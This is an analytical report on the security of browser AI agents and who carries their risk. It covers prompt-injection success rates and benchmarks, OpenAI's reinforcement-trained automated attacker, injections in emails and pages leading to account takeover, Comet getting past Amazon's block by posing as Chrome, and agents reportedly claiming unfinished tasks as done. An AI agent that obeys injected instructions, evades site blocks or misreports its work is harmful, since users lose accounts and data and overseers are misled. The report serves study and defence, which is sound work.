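The attacks changed most across Anthropic's tests, from a set of test cases to an automated attacker and then to human red-teamers. A change in the success rate can therefore reflect a change in the agent or in the strength of the attacks. The rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 8.0% to 17.6% between November 2025 and summer 2026, although the model was the same.

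Anthropic also had to change graders because it could no longer use the AI model that had graded the November results. It rechecked the old test with a stronger grader and manual review, which produced fewer false positives. Some attacks counted as successes in the November figures may therefore have failed.

The settings also differed. The November tests ran without extended thinking, while the 2026 post reports results with it because Fable 5 can't run with thinking turned off. In the browser test, thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards from 17.8% to 31.5%. It had the opposite effect in Anthropic's coding tests, so readers can't apply a standard correction.

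Finally, Anthropic's published rate leaves out attempts in which the model never reaches the page that contains the attack. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models, perhaps because it got less far with its tasks. A user might benefit from such failures by accident, but the rate does not reflect this.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 3.70% with thinking and without safeguards, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the same 129 environments. This is good evidence of progress against attacks of this kind, but weaker evidence about attacks designed for Opus 5.

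### How much the zero for Opus 5 proves

In auto mode, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments when the model used thinking and in 15 when it did not. The news site The Decoder covered the auto mode result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out the setup for people who approve Claude's actions manually, who have the probes but not the automatic classifier. Anthropic tested the model without safeguards and with its strongest safeguards, so the card gives no attack success rate in the browser for probes alone.

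Even with no successful attacks in 129 environments, the true share of environments that an attacker could break in ten attempts might be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the environments are a random sample of the attacks users face. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes check incoming content and the classifier checks outgoing actions. That design should help, but a hostile page may be able to influence both, because the classifier in Chrome can see a screenshot. The May safeguards helped less when Opus 4.8 controlled a desktop through its graphical interface. They lowered the success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and attackers broke eight of 14 test cases with the safeguards, compared with seven without them.

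Since the summer figures, Anthropic has run further prompt injection tests on Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to find prompt injections against Atlas. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the success or failure of its attempts. OpenAI chose this method because a harmful task may take many steps, and it is often unclear until the end whether the attack worked.

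The attacker can test an idea before it commits to it:

1. It proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as though it had encountered the injection on a page.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the injection and tries again, often several times, before it submits a final version.

OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, which an outside attacker would not have. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. One of these attacks led to the unwanted resignation letter. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and gave the update to all Atlas users.

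OpenAI did not publish a success rate or say how many injections the attacker tried, how many worked, or how often the same attacks worked after the update. It had published such figures for Operator, including the 23% rate on 31 scenarios. The December post shows that Atlas had been vulnerable to attacks that OpenAI's human testers had missed, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer the update made it. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

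### What Google and Perplexity have published

The technology news site VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and listed no prompt injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it listed one evaluation, which uses known attacks on connectors and reports a single score. The comparison covers documents about models, so it does not show what Google has measured or published about the agent in Chrome, where the origin limits and the User Alignment Critic matter as much as the model.

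BrowseSafe++, a study by Perplexity's researchers, measured how often attacks succeeded against models without a product's other safeguards, so it gives no success rate for the company's Comet browser.

### Tests from outside the vendors

BrowseSafe++ can be compared directly with Anthropic's figures because both teams tested Sonnet 5 without product safeguards. In Anthropic's browser test, 0.93% of attempts succeeded when the model used thinking, and at least one attempt succeeded in nine of 129 environments (7%). In BrowseSafe++, attacks eventually succeeded on 31% of tasks.

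Different tasks may explain part of this gap, but the automated attacker in BrowseSafe++ also had more chances to succeed. It had up to 64 tries and could revise its text after a failure, while Anthropic gave existing attacks ten tries each. A persistent attacker can probably succeed much more often against the model alone than the 7% Anthropic reported. Neither figure includes the probes and classifier that protect Claude's users.

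The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to an independent product test of Atlas, because they used the finished browser. But their success rate of about two thirds is for one kind of theft, with instructions they wrote for that purpose, so it is not an overall rate for Atlas. Hossen's experiment provides less evidence about any product, because he used an open-source framework.

A prompt injection benchmark offers a broader comparison of models. Anthropic and other developers built it with Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming competitions, and with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that it selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work across several models. An attacker with up to 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's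 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking of the models is probably more informative than the exact rates. Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards, while the rivals' public services may have included some, so this difference did not favour Claude. But the benchmark tests models on coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface, and does not test Atlas, Comet or Chrome's agent as products. Anthropic also helped build the benchmark, selected the attacks and published the results, so the comparison is only partly independent.

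A model can do well on this benchmark and still do poorly in a browser. Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, about eight times the rate for Opus 5.

### How small rates add up

A user may encounter more than one attack. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 11.2%, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70%.

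| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (August 2025, with safeguards) | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.4% (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5, summer 2026) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.08% (Opus 4.8, auto mode) | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

An attempt in this table is an attack that the agent reads, not a visit to a web page. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rare on public pages, so a user who asks for price comparisons may not reach ten attempts for years. A determined attacker who can write to a user's inbox might get the agent to read 100 attacks in a week.

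Repeated real attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. At 31.5% per attempt, ten independent attempts would break about 98% of the environments for Opus 4.8, but the red-teamers' attacks broke 62.8%. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder reported, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, 100 of them would have succeeded in more than 99% of cases.

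Successful attacks cluster in a few environments. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking and without safeguards in about 48 of 1,290 attempts, all in 11 of the 129 environments. In those 11, they worked more than four times in ten. Repeating an attack that the model already resists therefore gains the attacker little, but a user who meets one of the effective attacks is in much more danger than the average rate suggests.

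Repeated attempts still raise attackers' success rate considerably. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. An attacker who learns from each failure, like the automated one in BrowseSafe++, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed.

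Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers usually don't know which system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about an attacker who sends a stranger 200 emails, but it applies less to one who buys a Claude subscription, practises on their own account and publishes only the attack that works.

If 10,000 of a vendor's agents read a page containing an attack with a 0.3% chance of success, the attack will succeed against 30 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the agents may all be running the same model with the same safeguards, so most attacks could have no victims while one that happens to work could have thousands.

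### The harm behind a success

None of these rates measures how much damage a successful attack does. A test usually counts an attack as one success whether the agent reveals a shopping preference or deletes a mailbox. Anthropic judged the successful attacks against Fable 5 to be low-severity, but it does not describe them or say how it would classify the theft of a login code.

The damage depends heavily on which accounts the agent can reach. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in an email led to the takeover of the user's accounts on several platforms. In a browser profile with no other logins, the same attack would have exposed fewer accounts, even if Claude had followed the instructions just as readily.

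Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks an agent reads, times the share that succeed, times the damage per success. Suppose 3% of attacks succeed against one agent, but it can reach only a shop account where a thief could cost the user $50. Against another agent, 0.3% succeed, but it can reach a bank account holding $20,000. If each success costs the user the full amount, the expected loss per attack is $1.50 for the first agent and $60 for the second, even though attacks on the second succeed a tenth as often.

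## Why did vendors accept the added risk, and who objected?

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that an agent is more useful in the browser where people already work, and both admitted that some attacks would get through. Their announcements gave no figures for how much the user's existing logins add. Willison and the research firm Gartner thought the risk was too high. In their notices, Google and Anthropic leave responsibility with the user when something goes wrong.

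### The case for access

Anthropic called browser agents "inevitable" when it announced its pilot in August 2025. It had already connected Claude to calendars and documents, and it reasoned that because so much work happens in browsers, Claude would be much more useful if it could see pages, click buttons and fill in forms. OpenAI made a similar case for Atlas, saying its agent could help with everyday work "using the same space, context, and data" as the user.

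Anthropic later made a more specific argument about workplace tools that have no connector. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that needs invoices from several suppliers' portals. Claude opens each portal, reads the invoice and enters the amount and date. The user's existing logins save a sign-in at each portal.

Many companies also let only their own network or devices connect to internal systems, so a browser on an employee's work device can open systems that a vendor's remote browser could not, even with the right password. The user's browser also holds their open tabs. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, the security analyst Francis Fabrizi describes agents that combine information from all the open tabs.

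These reasons justify giving an agent some logins, but not all of them. The invoice task requires access to five portals, but not to a bank account or private mailbox. A separate profile on the same computer, like Brave's, could hold those five logins and still reach the company network. The user would have to sign in to each portal once, and the agent could no longer see the user's other tabs. Anthropic later narrowed its case. When it gave Claude its own browser in August 2026, it wrote that "a lot of web tasks don't need your browser, just a browser", as Gizmodo reported.

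### How useful were the agents?

Anthropic reported "appreciable improvements" when its staff used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and handle expense reports, but it didn't say how it had measured them. Its general release post includes detailed results on attacks but none on time saved or tasks completed. OpenAI also said in its December 2025 post on Atlas that the agent helps people get more done, but it gave no figure. To find out what logins add, a vendor would have to run the same tasks in the user's own browser and in a fresh one. None of the four vendors appears to have published such a comparison.

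Early reviewers were unimpressed. Willison compared Atlas's agent to someone using a mouse for the first time, and had not yet found a use for it. In *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, Platformer complained of the agent's "excruciating slowness" and doubted that it would do a job to the user's specifications. Both reviewers tried Atlas for a few hours at most, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, September 2026) reported that agents were not yet good at browsing on their own.

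Some people who worry about security still find the agents useful. Rob T Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told ITPro that "the productivity gains are real", but he questioned whether companies' security could cope with an agent that had so much access.

People were also curious about the new browsers. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* cites the security company Cyberhaven, which found in October 2025 that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed. Atlas had been released only days earlier, on 21 October. But one employee is enough to put a large company in that count, and installing the browser doesn't mean using its agent, which OpenAI offered only on some paid plans.

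### Commercial motives

Outside analysts described business reasons for Atlas that OpenAI's security post doesn't discuss. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, called Atlas an attempt to take market share from Google before Chrome could do more of what ChatGPT does. It also cited the analyst Benedict Evans, who saw Atlas as a way to distribute ChatGPT and collect data. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed out that a company with its own browser can follow what users do outside ChatGPT, and that handling their logins could help it sell things through agents.

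These are inferences, and they fit some vendors better than others. Anthropic released an extension for Google's browser, so a wish to own the browser can't explain its decision. Google already owned Chrome and may have wanted to defend it. Rivalry probably affected every vendor's timing. Anthropic came close to saying so when it cited the emergence of other browser agents as a reason its safety work was urgent.

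Vendors probably had a commercial reason to give agents the user's logins, since people are more likely to try an agent, and keep using it, if it works without any setup. Wanting to own the browser doesn't explain the choice, because OpenAI could have built Atlas and given its agent a separate profile.

### What the vendors told users

Anthropic presented its small pilot as a way to learn about the requests people make, the sites they visit and the attacks they face, which it argued internal tests could not reproduce. It also said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release, and wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before admitting many more people.

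OpenAI offered Atlas's agent to several groups of paying subscribers on launch day, as a preview with warnings. Willison complained that OpenAI said little about prompt injection in its launch post. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a long statement on X, and OpenAI referred Fortune (2025) to that statement when asked for comment.

In the statement, which Willison quotes, Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend significant time and money on it. He said attackers might try only to influence what the agent recommends to a shopper, or they might try to steal email or login details. Besides training and monitors, OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Its long-term goal was for people to trust the agent with their browser as they would their most trustworthy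 and security-aware colleague.

In the meantime, Stuckey advised using logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Narrow tasks make an attack harder because an unrelated action is easier to recognise. Trusting the site helps less, because strangers may be able to put text on it. The attacks on Comet and Operator came from text that strangers could post on Reddit and GitHub, which are both reputable companies. Most people would also call their email provider a very trusted site, although anyone can send them a message.

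Two months later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved. It also acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

Google calls auto browse an experimental feature. On its help page, Google writes that monitoring is the most important way for users to protect themselves and that Chrome's safeguards "aren't intended to replace" it. Google also warns there that the agent may buy something without permission or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

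In coverage of the Comet flaws, Perplexity addressed only individual reports. It said that it had fixed the reported flaw or, in LayerX's case, denied that the flaw affected security. None of its statements gave users a comparable account of the risk that remained.

### Willison's objection

Two days before Anthropic announced its pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Responding to the pilot, he praised Anthropic's openness about the risks and accepted that many people want this kind of automation. But he had trouble imagining how releasing it could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

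Willison worried that talk of "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect safeguards in a row, would give people a false sense of security. He argued that a safeguard that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes removes most of the harm because those mistakes happen more or less at random, but an attacker can keep looking for the 1% that gets through and then use it repeatedly.

Willison also rejected Stuckey's comparison of an AI agent to a trusted colleague. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. An AI system can't be held accountable in that way.

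When Atlas came out, Willison called its risks "insurmountably high" and said that its main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent at all times. This defence is probably weak, because the user can't see an instruction in white text on a white background and may not notice a wrong click until it has taken effect. Watching also takes the time the agent is supposed to save. Google recommends that users monitor its agent, but it also lets them work in other tabs while the agent runs, which is convenient but makes monitoring less likely.

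Stuckey's statement changed Willison's view only a little. He thought each new attack would work for less time because OpenAI could look for attacks across all its users, but that the first victims would still be unprotected. Stuckey had hoped that people would learn to use agents responsibly, as they had learned to avoid computer viruses. Willison replied that most people never did learn to avoid viruses, and that phones had made more progress against them because they tightly restrict what software can do.

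Willison's objection is hardest to answer where a vendor relies on the model's judgement, and easier where software keeps accounts out of the agent's reach. Training a model against an attack makes similar attacks less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail, whereas a vendor can usually fix an ordinary browser bug with a patch. This difference weakens the reply that nobody demands complete protection from email or ordinary browsers, and that people fall for scams too.

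Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argued that searching for attacks catches the obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow, and doubted that the tradeoff made sense for everyday users. Google's origin limits, announced the same month, partly meet his demand for limits on what agents may do.

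### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In a December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told companies to block AI browsers. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news article about the report, they define an AI browser as one with both an AI sidebar and an agent that can complete tasks on websites, including sites that require a login. Thurrott points out that Microsoft Edge already fits this definition. The analysts expected it to take "years, not months" to understand the risks.

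Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers Gartner cited. The table shows whether each danger would be smaller if the agent started without the user's existing logins. These answers are inferred, not Gartner's own.

| Danger | Would fewer logins help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes, partly | The agent may still obey, but it can reach fewer accounts |
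| Wrong actions, such as booking the wrong flight | Hardly | The task needs the account anyway |
| Passwords lost to phishing sites | Perhaps the reverse | More sign-ins give a fake login page more chances |
| Employees who have the agent take their security training | No | The employee would sign in for it |
| Company data sent to the AI vendor | Yes, partly | The agent can open fewer private pages, but still sends those it reads |

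Gartner's case is broader than Willison's. Even if a company solved prompt injection completely, its agent could still buy the wrong ticket or send confidential pages to an outside server. A remote browser would not remove these dangers either. Gartner doubted that anyone could eliminate all the risks, and thought companies with little tolerance for risk might need a longer ban.

Xu's January 2026 Computer Weekly article, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, advises companies to block AI browsers for now and run pilots once the browsers are more secure and reliable. It recommends that the pilots involve employees who understand AI well, on low-risk tasks without sensitive data. It also recommends reviewing the security of the servers behind the browser and preferring suppliers the company already trusts. The Japanese edition, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), also advises companies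 already running pilots to turn off data retention and have users regularly delete stored history.

Critics of the advice mostly doubted that a ban would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it futile because the technology had already spread through companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing each AI service instead. Employees had evidently installed Atlas within days, according to Cyberhaven's figure, which gives both critics some support but also shows why Gartner considered the matter urgent.

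Assessing each service may be no easier than enforcing a ban. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI says vendors will not let customers inspect how their models work or process prompts. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, wants companies to limit the sites an AI browser can reach and to scan whatever it downloads, even if they trust the vendor.

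### Do layered safeguards and gradual release make the risk acceptable?

Anthropic responded to the critics by starting with few users and adding safeguards as it learned. By the general release, it said its defences made it confident enough to offer the extension on every paid plan. A small pilot limits the number of victims, but it also gives criminals little reason to attack, so an absence of attacks during the pilot is little evidence of what will happen once millions of people use the product.

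Gradual release also depends on having a good way to decide when to expand. Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers in December 2025, shortly after publishing a 1.4% attack success rate that later proved too optimistic. The much better results came afterward, in 2026.

OpenAI relied more on finding and fixing weaknesses quickly. It showed that the updated Atlas agent flagged an attack that had worked before, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful prompt injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

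Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on the benefit. Suppose a user gives the agent 20 tasks a week that need an account, and using existing logins saves one minute on each. The user saves about 17 hours a year, worth about $347 at $20 an hour. If a successful attack would cost the user $20,000, the time saved is worth the risk only if the yearly chance of one is below about 1.7%. For someone with two such tasks a week, the limit is about 0.17%.

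These numbers are invented, and a user who uses the agent for work that would otherwise go undone could accept more risk. But the published attack success rates alone can't show whether the added risk is worth taking. Someone who uses the agent only to compare prices gains nothing from the logins and should accept no added risk.

Anthropic's advice suggests it still considers some of this risk too high. *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (Abdullahi) reports that, a year after the pilot began, the company's support pages still warned against using either of its browser systems for sensitive financial or medical data, or for other people's personal information. Following this advice strictly would mean keeping the agent out of most mailboxes, which are full of other people's personal information.

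### Who bears the loss?

Google tells users of auto browse, "You’re responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. Neither notice makes an exception for actions an attacker caused.

Despite such a notice, the user may not have to bear the whole loss. A shop may accept a return, a bank may refund a fraudulent payment, and a court may decide that a vendor can't pass on all its responsibility. But the user has to pursue these remedies, and a refund can't restore deleted emails or retract a resignation letter.

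Companies may have trouble insuring themselves against a browser agent's mistakes. Gartner (2026) reported in April that insurers were increasingly excluding AI from ordinary policies, and advised companies' lawyers to consider new policies written specifically for AI. Gartner was describing AI in general, so a particular policy might still cover such mistakes.

The vendor designs the safeguards, chooses the default settings and sees attacks across all its users. It may lose customers after a serious incident, but it has less financial reason to prevent smaller losses if a notice makes users responsible for them. Users know much less about the danger and can do little except watch the agent, restrict its logins or stop using it.

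Browser agents can harm people who did not install them or read their warnings. An agent that leaks a user's mailbox also exposes everyone who has written to that user, and those people may never learn that it disclosed their messages.

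## How do websites treat an agent that acts in a customer's account?

Some websites try to block browser agents. This is usually easier when the agent runs in a remote browser, because requests from an agent in the customer's own browser can look much like the customer's. Amazon has blocked agents from Perplexity and Meta. Its lawsuit against Perplexity raises the question of whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into an account when the site objects.

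### What the website can see

Each request to a site comes from an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A remote browser's requests usually come from a data centre. Few customers browse from one, so a site can block those requests without turning away many customers. An agent in the user's own browser uses the user's home or office connection and sends the cookies the site gave that customer. To block it, a site has to look for subtler clues and may turn away real customers by mistake.

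In *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for its current remote browser, OpenAI warns that a site may block the cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser. OpenAI says each site decides whether to block it.

A site can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away. The file names programs by their user-agent string, the label a program sends when it requests a page. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* counted 99 agents that Amazon's file barred from the whole site in September 2026, including Perplexity's crawler and Google's Project Mariner. But robots.txt can't enforce its rules, and it can single out only programs that send a distinctive label. Any program can also send ChatGPT's label, so a site that admits visitors by label alone may admit impostors.

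### How OpenAI signs its requests

OpenAI's cloud browser uses a system called Web Bot Auth, which replaces the label with a signature that a site can check. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. OpenAI keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the process for site owners:

1. The cloud browser signs each request it sends to a site. It adds the signature in a header, a line of information that accompanies the request. A second header describes what the signature covers, and a third names ChatGPT as the sender.
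2. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from a fixed address on ChatGPT's website.
3. It uses the key to check the signature. Someone without the private key can't produce a signature that passes, and changing a signed part of the request makes the check fail.
4. The site decides what to do with the request. It can admit the agent, block it or limit what it may do.

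Many sites leave the check to a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which does it automatically. The site's owner may still have to add a rule that lets the agent in. OpenAI says owners of sites hosted by Vercel don't have to do anything. So a small shop's policy on agents may be whatever its hosting company chose.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT, but not which customer the agent is working for or whether that customer wanted the action. The site identifies the customer from the session cookie. If a prompt injection takes control of the agent, the cloud browser will sign the attacker's requests just as it signs the customer's.

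Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may still come from an agent. Sites that block every signed agent give vendors a reason not to sign, because an agent passed off as an ordinary browser may get in.

Signing is also harder in the user's own browser. A vendor can't safely put its private key in software that anyone can download, because a forger could extract it. The vendor would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each copy of the browser a separate key.

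### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon on 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies settled terms.

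Comet instead worked in the customers' own accounts. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August 2025 and complained that it was identifying itself as Google Chrome. When Perplexity refused to identify the agent, Amazon blocked it. Kaba says Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how Comet identified itself.

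In the letter, Amazon demanded that Comet's agent identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon argued that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. It also argued that Comet endangered customers' data, citing published attacks on Comet.

Perplexity replied in a blog post called "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal, the company argued that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their own accounts, and that it inherits their permissions. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Amazon had another commercial interest,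 since it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

### The March injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

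On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continues, PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reported. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The cost of the staff time Amazon had spent blocking Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement.

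Chesney relied on an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day. Power Ventures had continued to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held the company liable even though the users had agreed to the messages.

Chesney's order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that she had delayed it for seven days and that by 17 March the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

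### The August ruling and where the browser runs

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. Smith's opinion depends on what it means to "access" a computer, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as entering the system. Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to Comet, the browser on the customer's machine. Comet then sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a saved address at checkout.

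Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while Comet's agent navigates the shop on its own, directed by Perplexity's servers. The judges sided with Perplexity. They saw the agent as a tool and found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with it. They also noted that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so Amazon's interpretation could turn customers who shop with Comet into criminals.

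Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet, but Amazon needed to show that this threatened Amazon itself.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling legally and technically correct. The ruling is narrow, because Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, or under the same law if new facts showed that it had more control over the agent.

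The court's reasoning seems to favour agents in the user's own browser. With a remote browser, the vendor's computers request the pages, so the vendor would have trouble arguing that it never contacted the site. The judges did not consider a remote browser, and a court might still decide that the user, not the vendor, is accessing the site. But vendors now have a possible legal reason to keep the browser on the user's device. The ruling doesn't explain the original move to users' browsers, because all four products were released before it.

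### The case in December 2026

According to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin says Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

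Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had cut parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

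The injunction therefore remains lifted, and Amazon still has to prove its surviving claims. The August ruling relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon can show that they do when someone uses the assistant on a phone, that reasoning may not apply to phone use.

### Two separate permissions

A customer who asks an agent to shop gives it permission to use the account. The site separately permits the customer to use its service, under terms that may exclude agents. Chesney treated Amazon's refusal as decisive even though the customer had given permission. The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether the customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal.

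Smith added that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control what its customers do on the site. Amazon did so in September 2026 with Muse, an assistant that Meta had launched earlier that month. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. Meta declined, according to Constantin. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a message saying "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

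Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords, and that its browsing would "appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal notes that Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but its conditions of use are an agreement with the shopper. The customer may therefore be the one who breaks the contract, and might lose their account, even if the agent does exactly what they asked.

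An agent can also have the site's permission without the user's. For example, a shop might accept ChatGPT's signed requests, and a prompt injection might then make the agent order something the user never wanted. Web Bot Auth would not reveal the problem, because the signature is genuine, and neither would the session cookie. Asking the user to confirm the purchase might reveal it, if the shop could be sure that a person answered and not the agent.

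### Did blocking push agents into users' own browsers?

None of the four vendors appears to have cited blocking as a reason to put an agent in the user's own browser, though it is an obvious one. OpenAI comes closest on its help page, where it suggests that people open a page in their own browser if a site blocks the cloud browser. But that advice is about a later product, and OpenAI doesn't use it to explain why it built Atlas.

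Perplexity's conduct is better evidence that a vendor valued getting past blocks. The company refused to give Comet's agent its own label, and Smith notes that one would have let Amazon block the agent. But this only explains why Perplexity didn't identify the agent, not why it built a browser.

Other evidence suggests that blocking was at most a secondary reason for the move. Google moved Mariner from the user's browser to virtual machines in 2025, which would have been an odd choice if blocking had been its main concern. OpenAI responded to blocking by signing its remote browser's requests and asking sites to admit them. Anthropic's main stated reason for its extension was how much work people do in browsers. Blocking probably made the user's own browser more attractive, but the evidence does not show that it caused the move.

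The advantage may also be temporary. Amazon detected and blocked Comet's agent in August 2025, even though it ran on customers' own computers and identified itself as Chrome.

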